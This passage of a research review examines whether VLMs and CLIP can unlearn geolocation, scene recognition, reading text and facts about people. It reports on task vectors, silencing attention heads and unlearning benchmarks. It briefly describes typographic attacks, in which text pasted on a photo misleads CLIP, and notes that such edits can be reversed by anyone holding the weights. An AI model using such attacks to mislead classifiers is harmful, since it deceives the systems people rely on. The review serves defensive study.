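Locatelli and colleagues also tested whether the top-ranked dimensions affect what a model writes. They took vectors for two photos from the first layer of the smaller Qwen model, at the last input token. They replaced the top-ranked dimensions of the first photo's vector with those of the second, then let the model continue. When they replaced half of the dimensions for a photo of the Step Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt with those for a photo of the Trevi Fountain, the model wrote a caption that put the Step Pyramid in Rome.

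Other swaps were less successful. Replacing 40% of the dimensions moved Cologne Cathedral to France, but replacing the same share did not move the Eiffel Tower to Cologne. Some captions garbled the names of buildings, and longer texts became repetitive or mixed features of both places.

An appendix gives results for 208 pairs of famous places, with random dimensions as a comparison. In the table, a place counts as having moved if the caption names the second photo's location, and as having kept its name if the caption still names the original sight. Each cell gives the result for the top-ranked dimensions first, then for random ones.

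| Share swapped | Moved | Kept its name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% / 0% | 97% / 98% | 0% / 0% |
| 40% | 1% / 0% | 73% / 76% | 1% / 0% |
| 50% | 12% / 2% | 33% / 41% | 2% / 1% |
| 60% | 78% / 41% | 12% / 20% | 11% / 6% |
| 70% | 93% / 83% | 5% / 10% | 4% / 7% |
| 100% | 97% / 97% | 3% / 3% | 3% / 3% |

The top-ranked dimensions clearly matter more than random ones, since swapping 60% of them changed the caption's location almost twice as often. But at that level, the caption usually no longer named the original sight. Only 11% of the swaps changed the location and kept the sight's name. The true figures are somewhat higher, because the scoring required exact matches and failed misspelt names.

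The first row is the most important for unlearning. The top 10% of dimensions support 90% of the probe's score, yet swapping them never changed the place. Replacing the whole vector changed the place in 97% of cases, so the vector evidently matters. Either the model also uses location information outside the dimensions that the probe ranks highest, or it reads location together with the identity of the building. Landmarks are a hard case because the name "Eiffel Tower" already implies Paris. The location of an ordinary street, which has no such name, might be easier to change, but the experiment covered only landmarks.

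### What the language part knows

Removing location information from the vision encoder would leave the language model's own knowledge of geography in place. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that a place's latitude and longitude can be read from the internal vectors of text-only models.

Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, gave three language models coordinates within Los Angeles or London, asked for a description of the surroundings, and compared the output with descriptions from Airbnb listings. Before fine-tuning, two of the models scored worse than a listing picked at random. Writing style may explain some of that, because an untuned model doesn't write like an Airbnb host. But the untuned models' internal vectors also showed hardly any spatial order when Chu and colleagues grouped them and plotted the groups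 on a map.

The models were then trained on listings from part of each city. With most ways of representing the coordinates, they described the withheld areas better than a baseline that copied the four nearest listings. A language model can therefore extend what it learns about some areas to others it has no data on.

These tests supply the coordinates that a model doing geolocation would have to produce. A model may be able to match a shop's name to its district but unable to identify what lies at a given latitude and longitude. The results therefore don't rule out precise knowledge of places in the language part of a VLM.

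### Which cues give which precision

Since the probes recover only coarse location, the best evidence about precise guesses comes from changing the photos. For *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) assembled 525 outdoor photos from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and direct statements of the location. Their procedure, GeoTrace, has a model list the visual clues in a photo and then use web searches as it narrows the location from country to street. Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.7% of the photos within 1 km, and GPT-5 mini 17.0%.

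Shi and colleagues then counted the clues in Gemini's written reasoning. When the model placed a photo within 1 km of its true location, the reasoning mentioned signs in 69% of cases and small pieces of infrastructure in 66%. When the guess was coarser but still within 200 km, it mentioned vegetation in 75% of cases and climate in 75%. They conclude that broad properties of a scene support coarse guesses, while small local clues support precise ones.

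The counts alone are weak evidence. A model's account of its reasoning may leave out what decided the guess, and Shi and colleagues counted only successes, so signs may be just as common in the failures. A more direct test comes from their work on image-editing defences, where one baseline painted over the revealing clues. GPT-5 mini's hits within 1 km fell from 17.0% to 10.9%, while hits within 25 km fell from 48.4% to 44.0% and hits within 2,500 km from 87.0% to 84.4%. The larger drop at 1 km supports the conclusion about scale, although the model kept nearly two thirds of its hits at that distance.

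Some of the precision also comes from outside the model. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-5 mini for the location directly, without web search, it placed 7.6% of photos within 1 km, less than half the share it placed with GeoTrace. Within 2,500 km, the two methods were almost equal, at 86.3% and 87.0%. Unlearning can't remove information that a model finds online, though it might remove the model's knowledge of what to look for.

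The evidence from South Korea is more mixed. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) built KoreaGEO, a benchmark of 1,080 Korean street-view photos. They covered the important text by hand in 120 photos of shopping and leisure areas and tested seven models before and after. The share of photos located to within 1 km fell for six of the seven models. It dropped from 23.3% to 17.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 13.3% to 9.2% for GPT-4o, while o3 located only one fewer photo.

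The drop is proportionally similar at 1 km and 100 km, although Wang and colleagues say it is especially marked at short distances. Averaged over the seven models, hits within 1 km fell from 11.8% to 9.0%, and hits within 100 km fell from 69.9% to 55.7%. Each is a loss of between a fifth and a quarter. In percentage points, six of the seven models lost more at 100 km. Hits within 100 m were too rare to compare, at four photos or fewer per model.

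This is probably because the prompt had already told the models that the photos were Korean. Climate and plants help identify a part of the world, but they help much less in telling apart cities within one fairly small country, so the models needed text even to choose the city. Results from the full benchmark fit this explanation. Accuracy within 20 km was 24.3% for photos with a lot of greenery and 36.5% for photos with little.

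Wang and colleagues also checked whether the models might be relying on memorized Street View images. They took 270 new photos in Seoul and compared the models' accuracy on these with their accuracy on Street View photos of the city. The share of photos located to within 1 km fell from 28.5% to 23.7% for Gemini but rose from 23.3% to 28.2% for o3. Memorized images may have helped Gemini a little, but most of the skill carries over to new photos.

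Precise location therefore looks easier to separate from general competence than coarse location does, at least when it depends on signs. To use a shop sign, a model must read the name and link it to the shop's location, and it could in principle lose that link and still read the name. Coarse location relies on vegetation, climate and building styles, which a model needs for describing almost any outdoor scene. However, this conclusion is about cues in photos, and being able to cover a sign doesn't prove that the matching knowledge is stored in a separate part of the weights. The probes so far are too coarse to settle that.

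### A comparison with X-rays

Recognising a patient's race from an X-ray is another skill that doesn't seem to depend on any single cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. On data from other hospitals, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5.

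Gichoya and colleagues then searched for the cue. Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only about 0.65. Removing bone-density information left the score for Black patients at 0.96. Networks still did well on images filtered to keep only fine texture, even when people could no longer make out any anatomy. Heavy blurring lowered scores much more, to between 0.64 and 0.72, but networks scored better than chance even on images of 4 × 4 pixels.

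They also divided the X-rays into nine squares. In most cases one square was sufficient for almost the full score, but no particular square was necessary, since removing any one made little difference. Locatelli and colleagues tested only whether their dimensions were sufficient, not whether they were necessary.

The comparison fits coarse geolocation best. Race has only a few categories in these datasets, so one weak signal can provide much of the information needed to predict it, whereas placing a photo within 1 km takes far more information.

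Erasure inside the model may work even when no cue can be isolated in the image. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from the vectors of three image models. This removed most of the demographic information that linear probes could recover. It also narrowed the gaps between age groups in how often classifiers labelled ill patients healthy, which suggests that the classifiers had relied on the erased information or on something correlated with it. A few directions might also hold much of the linear signal for coarse location, even if the cues are spread across the photo.

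Erasing those directions may still leave traces, as it did with the chest tubes. He and colleagues found the same kind of leakage in all four vision models they tested on photos of faces.

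## Experiments that remove a visual skill from CLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP's image encoder and text encoder together on captioned images, so that a photo and its caption have similar vectors. CLIP can then classify a photo without extra training by comparing the photo's vector with the vectors of phrases such as "a photo of a church" and picking the closest.

Any list of class names defines a skill that researchers can test in CLIP. LLaVA and many other VLMs use CLIP's vision encoder. The main unlearning experiments on CLIP target skills other than geolocation, but two of these skills, recognising scenes and reading text, are parts of geolocation.

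### Subtracting a task vector

One method starts by making the model better at the skill it is supposed to lose. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned CLIP on a target task and recorded how much each weight changed. They call this list of changes a task vector:

τ = θ_ft − θ_pre

Here θ_pre stands for the pretrained weights and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning. To remove the skill, they moved the pretrained weights in the opposite direction:

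θ_new = θ_pre − λτ

The number λ sets the strength of the subtraction. The hope is that if moving along τ improves one task, moving in the opposite direction will harm that task and little else.

Ilharco and colleagues did this separately for eight image-classification tasks, with ImageNet as the control. For each task, they tried strengths from 0 to 1 and kept the largest one at which the model retained at least 95% of its original ImageNet accuracy. The control scores are therefore stable partly by design, and the more informative result is how far accuracy on the target task falls within that limit.

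The table gives accuracy in per cent for their largest model, a CLIP ViT-L/14, which scored 75.5% on ImageNet before any subtraction.

| Target task | Classes | Original | Fine-tuned | After subtraction | ImageNet after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 76.4 | 99.8 | 2.7 | 74.9 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 50.6 | 99.3 | 6.5 | 72.2 |
| House-number digits (SVHN) | 10 | 58.6 | 98.0 | 6.7 | 72.7 |
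| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 10 | 60.2 | 99.2 | 7.3 | 73.3 |
| Aerial images (RESISC45) | 45 | 71.0 | 96.9 | 19.7 | 72.9 |
| Textures (DTD) | 47 | 55.4 | 83.7 | 26.7 | 72.2 |
| Car models (Cars) | 196 | 77.8 | 92.8 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 397 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 50.8 | 72.6 |

Digit recognition collapsed, while scene recognition kept about three quarters of its accuracy. The scene result is discouraging for geolocation, because SUN397, which tests scene recognition, is the listed task that most resembles it. The model has to judge a whole view, and no single object determines the answer. The subtraction did lower scene accuracy more than a random change of the same size, which only reduced it to 66.9%.

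The edited model scored 2.7% on MNIST, well below the roughly 10% that a model without the skill would get by guessing among the ten digits or always giving the same answer. To score that low, it must still distinguish the digits well enough to avoid the correct answer. This looks more like suppression than removal, and a probe could probably still read digits from the model's vectors.

Classes shared between ImageNet and SUN397 explain very little of why scenes resisted removal. SUN397 includes classes such as "church" and "tower" that overlap with ImageNet, the control, so damage to scene recognition could have shown up in the control and stopped the subtraction early. To test this, Ilharco and colleagues dropped every ImageNet class filed under "structure" or "geological formation" and repeated the experiment. Scene accuracy ended at 48.1% instead of 50.8%. Dropping wheeled vehicles from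 the control made no difference to the result for cars.

Shared features might still explain the result. An ImageNet photo of a dog may have a kitchen or a beach in the background, and features for grass or brick can help with both tasks. In the repeated experiment, ImageNet accuracy ended at 72.4%, just above the limit of 72.3%, so damage to the remaining classes probably stopped the subtraction.

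Ilharco and colleagues suggest a different reason. Subtraction tended to work better when fine-tuning had improved the task a lot, perhaps because a small improvement gives a less clear direction to reverse. Scenes gained only 14 points from fine-tuning. But the size of the gain explains little of the difference between tasks in the ViT-L/14 results. Cars gained 15 points and then lost 46 under subtraction, while scenes lost 17.5. MNIST gained 23 points and lost 74.

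Gradient ascent gave a better trade-off between forgetting the targets and keeping ImageNet accuracy than task vectors did when Ilharco and colleagues moved the weights only part of the way from the original model to the gradient-ascent model. Run in full, gradient ascent cut average accuracy on the eight targets to 3.9%, against 19.0% for subtraction, but it also cut ImageNet accuracy to 16.3%. That comparison was unfair to gradient ascent because only the subtraction's strength had been tuned. They recommend the partial version for behaviour that a model already shows strongly, which would include geolocation in current VLMs.

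### More strength and a second control

A task vector only works on models with the same architecture and starting weights. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (Park and Cho, 2026) avoids this limit by recording how fine-tuning changes a model's similarity scores instead of its weights. For each pair of N sample images and M class names, it measures the change in cosine similarity between the image's vector and the name's vector. The result is an N × M table that can be applied to any CLIP-like model.

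To remove the skill from another model, they use least squares to find a matrix A that would reproduce the table there, and then apply it in reverse to the model's image vectors:

f_new(x) = (I − λA) f(x)

Here f(x) is the original vector for image x, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. In most of the models, the edit can be merged into the last layer of the image encoder.

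Park and Cho tested this on eight tasks and six families of models, always taking the table from a different family. At half strength (λ = 0.5), target accuracy fell by 23.0 points on average and ImageNet accuracy by 1.7. At full strength, the losses were 35.2 and 6.7 points. The first half of the edit lowered target accuracy by about 13 points for each point of ImageNet accuracy lost, compared with only about 2.5 points for the second half.

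Stronger edits did even more damage to general accuracy. In the four families for which Park and Cho continued the sweep, raising λ from 2 to 4 lowered target accuracy from 15.4% to 7.3% and ImageNet accuracy from 47.0% to 21.6%. They point out that nothing in their least-squares objective protects other abilities, so a stronger edit keeps changing everything else after the target skill is gone.

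They also compared their edit with plain weight subtraction, using a model's own fine-tuning results, and added CIFAR-100 as a second control. The table gives average accuracy at full strength. The adapter version of their method trains small additions throughout the image encoder instead of changing one layer.

| Method | Target task | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 58.3 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
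| Weight subtraction | 28.2 | 63.5 | 70.0 |
| Matrix edit | 22.1 | 74.3 | 67.3 |
| Adapter | 26.4 | 75.6 | 70.2 |

Weight subtraction lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy by over 13 points, but it would look nearly harmless if ImageNet were the only control, as it was in the 2022 experiments. Ordinary fine-tuning can do equally uneven damage. In Park and Cho's tests, training a model on traffic signs lowered its CIFAR-100 accuracy by 30.8 points on average and its ImageNet accuracy by 1.4. A developer who removed geolocation and then checked only one general benchmark could easily miss a large loss in another skill.

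Scene recognition also stood out in experiments that added skills instead of removing them. An edit taken from another model raised accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images by 33.6 points on average but lowered accuracy on SUN397 scenes by 1.2. Even an edit from the model's own fine-tuning raised scene accuracy by only 2.0 points. The matrices that different models needed for the same task had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 for EuroSAT and 0.07 for scenes. The skill of recognizing car models was about as hard to transfer, so having many fine-grained classes may matter as much as how diffuse the skill is.

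An edit may work less well on photos from a collection that wasn't used to build it. Park and Cho combined edits built from two collections of aerial or satellite photos and measured accuracy on a third. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 76.1%, whereas an edit built from the third collection gave 90.2%. They tested only edits that add skills. If removal generalizes in the same way, an edit built from one set of street photos would remove only part of a model's ability to locate photos from another set.

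The matrix edit also leaves most of the original information in place. The matrix I − λA will usually have an inverse, and anyone who applies that inverse recovers the direction of every original image vector. CLIP's comparisons use only this direction. A VLM that takes its image vectors from an earlier layer, as LLaVA does, would bypass an edit to the last layer.

### Weight disentanglement

Ideally, subtracting a task vector would change a model's outputs on the target task's images and nowhere else. Researchers call this property weight disentanglement. For a single subtraction it requires

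f(x; θ_pre − λτ) = f(x; θ_pre) for every image x outside the target task

where f(x; θ) is the output of a model with weights θ.

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, ask when models have this property. For small changes in the weights, they approximate the output by a straight line:

f(x; θ_pre − λτ) ≈ f(x; θ_pre) − λ τ · J(x)

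J(x) is the gradient of the output for image x with respect to the weights, which measures how sensitive that output is to each weight. The subtraction doesn't change the output for x if τ · J(x) = 0. The damage to another task depends on an inner product between what the edit changes and what that task uses, much as in Dolgova and Stich's theorem on linear regression.

Liu, Yin and colleagues prove that the product is zero if the two tasks rely on separate features in each layer. They concede that real tasks often share features, in which case the proof does not apply. The product is therefore unlikely to be zero for geolocation and plant recognition.

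Their remedy changes how the task vector is made. During fine-tuning they add a penalty to the loss:

L = L_task + γ · Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖²

ΔW is the change in one layer's weight matrix, the sum runs over the layers, and γ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty pushes the columns of ΔW to be perpendicular to each other and of length 1. Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that this also limits the size of the task vectors and makes those for different tasks nearly perpendicular. Their argument relies partly on the approximation that J(x) for a typical image points in roughly the same direction as the vector for that image's task.

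They tested the penalty, called OrthoReg, on the same eight tasks with the same 95% rule. The table gives ViT-L/14's average target accuracy after subtraction, where lower is better. Its accuracy before subtraction was 64.5%.

| How the task vector was made | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| Fine-tuning attention layers only | 24.9 | 14.7 |
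| Small adapters on attention layers | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| Tangent task arithmetic | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The penalty improved the weakest results most, but the best result came without it. Tangent task arithmetic fine-tunes a linear approximation of the model, so the straight-line formula above holds exactly, but it can double memory use and make training two to three times slower.

The tangent result also suggests that scene recognition can be subtracted more thoroughly than it was in the 2022 experiments. If scene accuracy had stayed at 50.8%, the other seven tasks would have had to average 2.3% for the overall average to be 8.4%, even though guessing gives about 10% on three of them. If those seven had fallen to the level of guessing, scene accuracy would have been about 30%. So the way Ilharco and colleagues made their task vectors probably explains part of the earlier difficulty in removing scene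 recognition.

Geolocation also raises a problem that these experiments don't, because people will ask a VLM to describe a street photo as well as to locate it. In the definition of weight disentanglement, each task has its own images, and the edit only has to leave images from outside the target task alone. Every street photo belongs to the target task, so a model could satisfy the definition and still lose the ability to describe streets. Testing for this would require asking the model both to locate and to describe the same photos.

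### Silencing the heads that read text

CLIP can read text in images, which makes it easy to fool. If somebody sticks a note with the word "goose" on a photo of a cat, CLIP may classify the photo as a goose. Researchers call this a typographic attack, and most of the work on removing CLIP's ability to read aims to prevent it.

Ilharco and colleagues also tried subtraction to remove CLIP's ability to read text in images. They printed class names over unrelated SUN397 photos, fine-tuned CLIP to name the printed word instead of the scene, and subtracted the resulting task vector. Reading accuracy fell sharply with little change in ImageNet accuracy, especially in the larger models.

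In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the parts of the network that read text. CLIP's image encoder divides a photo into patches and keeps a vector for each, plus an extra vector, the class token, that builds up a summary of the whole image. Attention heads move information between these vectors. Hufe and colleagues fitted linear probes to the class token at every layer, using photos with a misleading word pasted on. Information about the object built up gradually across layers, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network.

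To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers pasted words near the bottom of 10,000 photos that originally had little text. For each head, they measured what share of the class token's attention to image patches went to the patches containing the word. Most heads gave these patches no extra attention, but a few in the later layers gave them much more.

They then went through the heads from the highest score down and tried silencing each one, which means setting its contribution to the class token to zero. They kept a head silenced only if this improved accuracy on photos with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on clean photos would have dropped by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. None of this requires training the model.

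The table gives the results, in per cent, for five sizes of CLIP before and after the skill was removed. The clean photos are from ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and the misleading ones are the same kind of photo with a wrong class name pasted on. In the reading test, the model had to choose from a short list the word shown in an image.

| Model | Heads silenced | Misleading text | Clean photos | Reading words |
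|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 → 66.8 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 → 72.2 | 79.8 → 79.5 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 → 75.3 | 83.7 → 83.4 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 → 68.8 | 83.2 → 82.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 → 78.6 | 85.1 → 84.7 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

This works well as a defence and reduces accuracy on clean photos only a little. The largest drops on other clean datasets were 1.7 points on aircraft and 1.2 on food, both for ViT-L. In a CLIP model specialised for skin lesions, silencing the reading heads slightly improved accuracy on three of four clean datasets.

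The last column matters most for unlearning, and its results are much less impressive. The three largest models kept between 73% and 81% of their reading scores. Hufe and colleagues chose the heads to stop words in an image from overriding the objects, and a model can ignore those words without losing the ability to read them.

Silencing also affects only the class token. The patch vectors still carry information about the text, and Hufe and colleagues warn that systems such as LLaVA use those vectors. A VLM built on one of these "dyslexic" encoders might therefore read a street sign about as well as before.

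### Finding the heads without labels

Hufe and colleagues needed labelled photos to decide which heads to silence. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, achieve most of the same effect without them. They train a sparse dictionary for the heads in the last fifth of the network's layers, which describes each head's output as a combination of a few features chosen from a large set. They then look at which images activate each feature.

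The images that activate a feature for Siamese cats resemble each other, while those that activate a feature for a piece of text may share nothing except similar lettering. Liu, Ye and colleagues measure this difference with the clarity score, the average similarity between CLIP's vectors for the images that activate a feature. A head whose features score unusually low for its layer is probably a reading head. They also use a text attribution score, which measures how much the patches with pasted text contribute to a feature compared with the rest of the image. Although the two scores measure different things, they identify similar heads in the late layers.

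In the selected heads, Dyslexify makes the class token attend only to itself, so it takes in nothing from the patches. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five CLIP models. RTA-100 and Disentangling consist of photos with real sticky notes. The Dyslexify row comes from that paper's own comparison.

| Method | Clean photos | RTA-100 | Disentangling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 |
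| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 |
| Clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 |
| Text attribution score | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 |

ViT-bigG/14 had one larger loss than the averages show, 2.9 points on clean photos. To reduce such losses, Liu, Ye and colleagues also built an adaptive version that silences a selected head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on photos without text. This version reduced the worst loss to 0.4 points and kept most of the protection.

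The clarity score is label-free, but the cut-off for the text attribution score was tuned on a small set of synthetic attacks. The adaptive version also needs such a set to choose its threshold.

The adaptive version is a better defence, but it is a worse candidate for unlearning because it is designed to suppress the skill. It keeps the reading heads intact and switches them off when they respond strongly. This would be useful for a company that controls how its model runs, but anyone with the weights can leave out the switch.

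### Taking the text out of the images

A simpler defence is to remove the text before the photo reaches the model. As a baseline, Hufe and colleagues used a text detector to find the words in each photo and then blurred them. Blurring protected every model better than Dyslexify did. With ViT-G, accuracy on photos with misleading words was 79.6% after blurring and 68.8% after silencing heads, and blurring changed accuracy on clean photos by no more than 0.3 points. However, blurring leaves the model's ability to read intact, and the detector has to run on every photo.

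Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, removed images containing text from CLIP's data before training and found that the resulting model was harder to fool with pasted words. Such a model has little chance to learn to read, so it comes close to the reference model that unlearning experiments need, though the detector may have missed some text. A tester could retrain it and a dyslexic model on the same labelled words and compare how fast they learn to read.

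Filtering out images that contain text requires a new training run, and the model misses whatever else those images would have taught, such as what shopfronts and packaging look like. That may be acceptable for text, because a detector can find it and many photos have none. A similar filter for geolocation would have to drop most photos taken outdoors.

### Why reading may separate more cleanly than scenes

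The best direct comparison comes from Ilharco and colleagues, who used the same subtraction method on both kinds of skill. It greatly reduced how well CLIP read printed words and nearly eliminated its correct answers on digits, but scene recognition kept three quarters of its original accuracy.

Hufe and colleagues could find the heads that read text because they knew which image patches contained the word and could check which heads attended to them. Nobody can mark the patches that make a street look Mexican in the same way, and a head that attends to any one of the cues probably serves other purposes too.

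When a skill develops within the network may also affect how easily it can be removed. In CLIP, information about words reaches the class token late and abruptly, through a small number of heads that can be blocked. Information about objects accumulates over many layers. Scene recognition probably develops more like object recognition, although Hufe and colleagues didn't test scenes. If so, blocking a few late heads would leave most scene recognition intact, and blocking early ones would damage nearly everything CLIP does.

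The choice of control tests also makes the results for reading look better than they are. A model can recognise a dog, an aircraft or a plate of food without reading, so scores on those tests barely change when reading gets worse. Tests with book covers, medicine packets or shopfronts would presumably show larger losses. The control tests don't favour scene recognition in this way, because ordinary photos of objects contain scenes. Some of the apparent difference between the skills may therefore come from the choice of tests.

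Dyslexify also removed reading only partially. ViT-bigG kept 73% of its reading score, about the same share as ViT-L/14 kept of its scene accuracy after subtraction. The tests and methods differ too much for a close comparison, but the results suggest that removing reading does less damage to other skills, though it may not remove the target skill more completely.

This helps only modestly with geolocation. An encoder that couldn't read would probably place fewer photos within 1 km of their true location, but users want a VLM to read signs and menus. Coarse geolocation also looks much more like scene recognition than reading.

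None of these papers reports, among its main results, how quickly the lost skill returns when someone retrains the edited model, so neither subtraction nor silencing has been shown to resist relearning, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. Anyone who has the task vector can add it back and recover the original weights exactly. Dyslexify doesn't retrain any part of the network, so if the silenced heads' weights are still in the file, switching those heads back on restores the original model without training.

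## Experiments on unlearning in vision-language models

CLIP matches images with phrases, but a VLM answers questions, so a skill can show up in many more ways. A model that won't name the person in a photo may still answer "yes" when asked whether the photo shows that person. Most unlearning experiments on VLMs also have a much narrower target than scene recognition. They try to remove facts about particular people that the model has learned to link to their faces.

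### Invented faces with invented facts

*Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind TOFU to images. Its benchmark, FIUBench, pairs each of 400 dissimilar computer-generated faces with a random name, address, phone number, job, income, health record and criminal history. GPT-4o wrote 20 question-and-answer pairs about each profile, 8,000 in all. When the researchers asked an ordinary VLM the questions about 100 of the faces, its answers matched only 3.4% of the private details, so the model had little prior knowledge that could distort the test.

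Ma and colleagues first fine-tune a VLM on all 400 profiles, then try to make it unlearn 20 of them. Their reference model is the same VLM fine-tuned on only the other 380. The table gives results for a model with 3 billion parameters, then one with 11 billion. KL minimisation is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. Refusal training replaces the private answers with sentences such as "I cannot answer that."

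| Method | Answers about other faces | General tests | Private keywords revealed | Membership score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 83.3 / 80.2 | 100 / 100 | 13.3 / 14.8 | 12.3 / 12.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.0 / 0.5 | 60.8 / 0.0 | 14.0 / 1.6 | 13.0 / 15.3 |
| Gradient difference | 37.1 / 23.7 | 79.5 / 52.1 | 18.9 / 21.9 | 12.6 / 18.2 |
| KL minimisation | 56.7 / 27.9 | 93.3 / 60.5 | 41.2 / 4.5 | 42.1 / 13.7 |
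| Refusal training | 33.6 / 42.5 | 90.6 / 91.5 | 6.9 / 0.3 | 64.2 / 42.3 |

The general tests measure basic perception and whether the model names objects that aren't in the image, with scores scaled so that the reference model gets 100. The membership score comes from an attack that uses the model's word probabilities to estimate whether the model was trained on an answer. A high score means that traces of that training remain.

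No method came close to the reference model on every measure. Gradient ascent brought the smaller model's private answers down to the reference level, but the model also lost most of what it knew about the other 380 people. In the larger model, it destroyed general performance. Refusal training did much less general damage and almost stopped the leaks, but its membership scores stayed far above the reference level. Ma and colleagues conclude that refusal training doesn't truly remove the knowledge, so it is a form of suppression.

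Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the exact questions and answers in the forget set with GPT-4o's descriptions of the same private facts. The smaller model's overall utility was higher than with gradient difference on the exact pairs (73.5 against 61.6), but the membership score rose from 13.0 to 50.1. So unlearning worked poorly even when only the wording differed from what the model had learned. A forget set for geolocation would differ much more from the original training data, since nobody has a list of the photos and captions from which the model learned the skill. When the researchers enlarged the forget set to 10% of the faces, the methods based on gradient ascent removed everything they were supposed to, but utility fell to as little as 20%.

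FIUBench's definition of unlearning also excludes skills like geolocation. Ma and colleagues define VLM unlearning as forgetting knowledge that is paired with an image but unrelated to its visible attributes, and they warn that unlearning visible attributes could badly damage a model's vision. An invented address can't be inferred from a face, so a model can forget the address without getting worse at perceiving the face. But the location of a street photo is inferred from its visible details.

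Newer benchmarks still mostly target information about people. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) fine-tunes six VLMs on 60 identities before unlearning, and *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) likewise does this with personal profiles. *OFFSIDE* (2025) targets misinformation instead, but all three targets are collections of separate facts.

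### Telling a model to forget

In *Can VLMs Truly Forget?*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the two-stage design makes it impossible to tell which step caused a later loss, because fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can damage a model before unlearning starts. Their benchmark, VLM-UnBench, avoids this problem by leaving the weights unchanged and testing whether an instruction in the prompt can make a model behave as if it had forgotten something. Its results therefore concern how well models follow instructions, and they can't show whether changing the weights would remove a skill.

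VLM-UnBench has four levels of target. At the object level, the model should stop recognising things such as dogs, and at the scene level, places such as airport terminals. The attribute level covers properties such as colour and behaviour, and the privacy level covers celebrities and brand logos. The images come from seven existing datasets. Every question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Tan and colleagues put the questions to 13 configurations of open models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, under five conditions:

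- The baseline prompt contains only the question and the options.
- The soft instruction lists all the forbidden classes and asks the model not to identify them, and to choose another option if the right answer is among them.
- The medium instruction states that the listed classes "have been unlearned" and tells the model not to select them.
- The hard oracle prompt gives the correct answer for the photo and tells the model not to choose it.
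- The reverse oracle prompt states that the photo does not show the target and asks for the most likely remaining option.

The next table gives accuracy on the forbidden classes, in per cent, for Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, one of the strongest models in the test.

| Target | Baseline | Soft | Medium | Hard oracle | Reverse oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 0 | 32.9 |
| Aerial scenes | 80.0 | 59.2 | 64.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
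| Celebrities | 95.3 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 0.7 | 62.7 |
| Colours | 48.0 | 24.3 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 49.0 |

Under the soft and medium instructions, accuracy mostly stayed near the baseline across models and datasets, and accuracy on other classes was also fairly stable. Accuracy dropped sharply mainly when the prompt revealed the answer. Tan and colleagues treat these drops as obedience, since a model that scores 0% on a four-option test is using the right answer to avoid choosing it. They found objects and scenes the hardest to suppress.

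The evidence for objects is clearer than the evidence for scenes. With aerial photos, the soft instruction lowered Qwen's accuracy by 21 points and Gemma's by 14, larger drops than either model showed with celebrities. Tan and colleagues report that recognition of indoor scenes was less affected. The object questions were also so easy that most models scored close to 100%, so a model could become much less certain without getting more answers wrong. The three "Thinking" versions of Qwen often scored near 25% even without an instruction. Tan and colleagues attribute this to weak performance under the multiple-choice format, so the results for those versions are weak evidence about forgetting.

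The soft instruction also raised Qwen's accuracy on colours it was allowed to name from 46.8% to 61.2%, probably because the list of forbidden colours ruled out some wrong options.

An instruction against geolocation could forbid the task of locating photos instead of listing the world's places. The behaviour of deployed systems suggests that models may follow such an instruction more readily than a list of classes, but this would still suppress the skill rather than remove it.

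### Which step does the damage

To show how serious the problem with preliminary fine-tuning can be, Tan and colleagues cite a result in which gradient ascent and NPO reportedly cut a fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B's score on MMMU, a broad exam with images, from 54.1% to 22.3%. They credit this result to the 2024 paper that introduced MMMU, but that paper came out some months before Qwen2-VL, so it can't contain the experiment. The citation probably refers to the exam, and the origin of the result is unknown.

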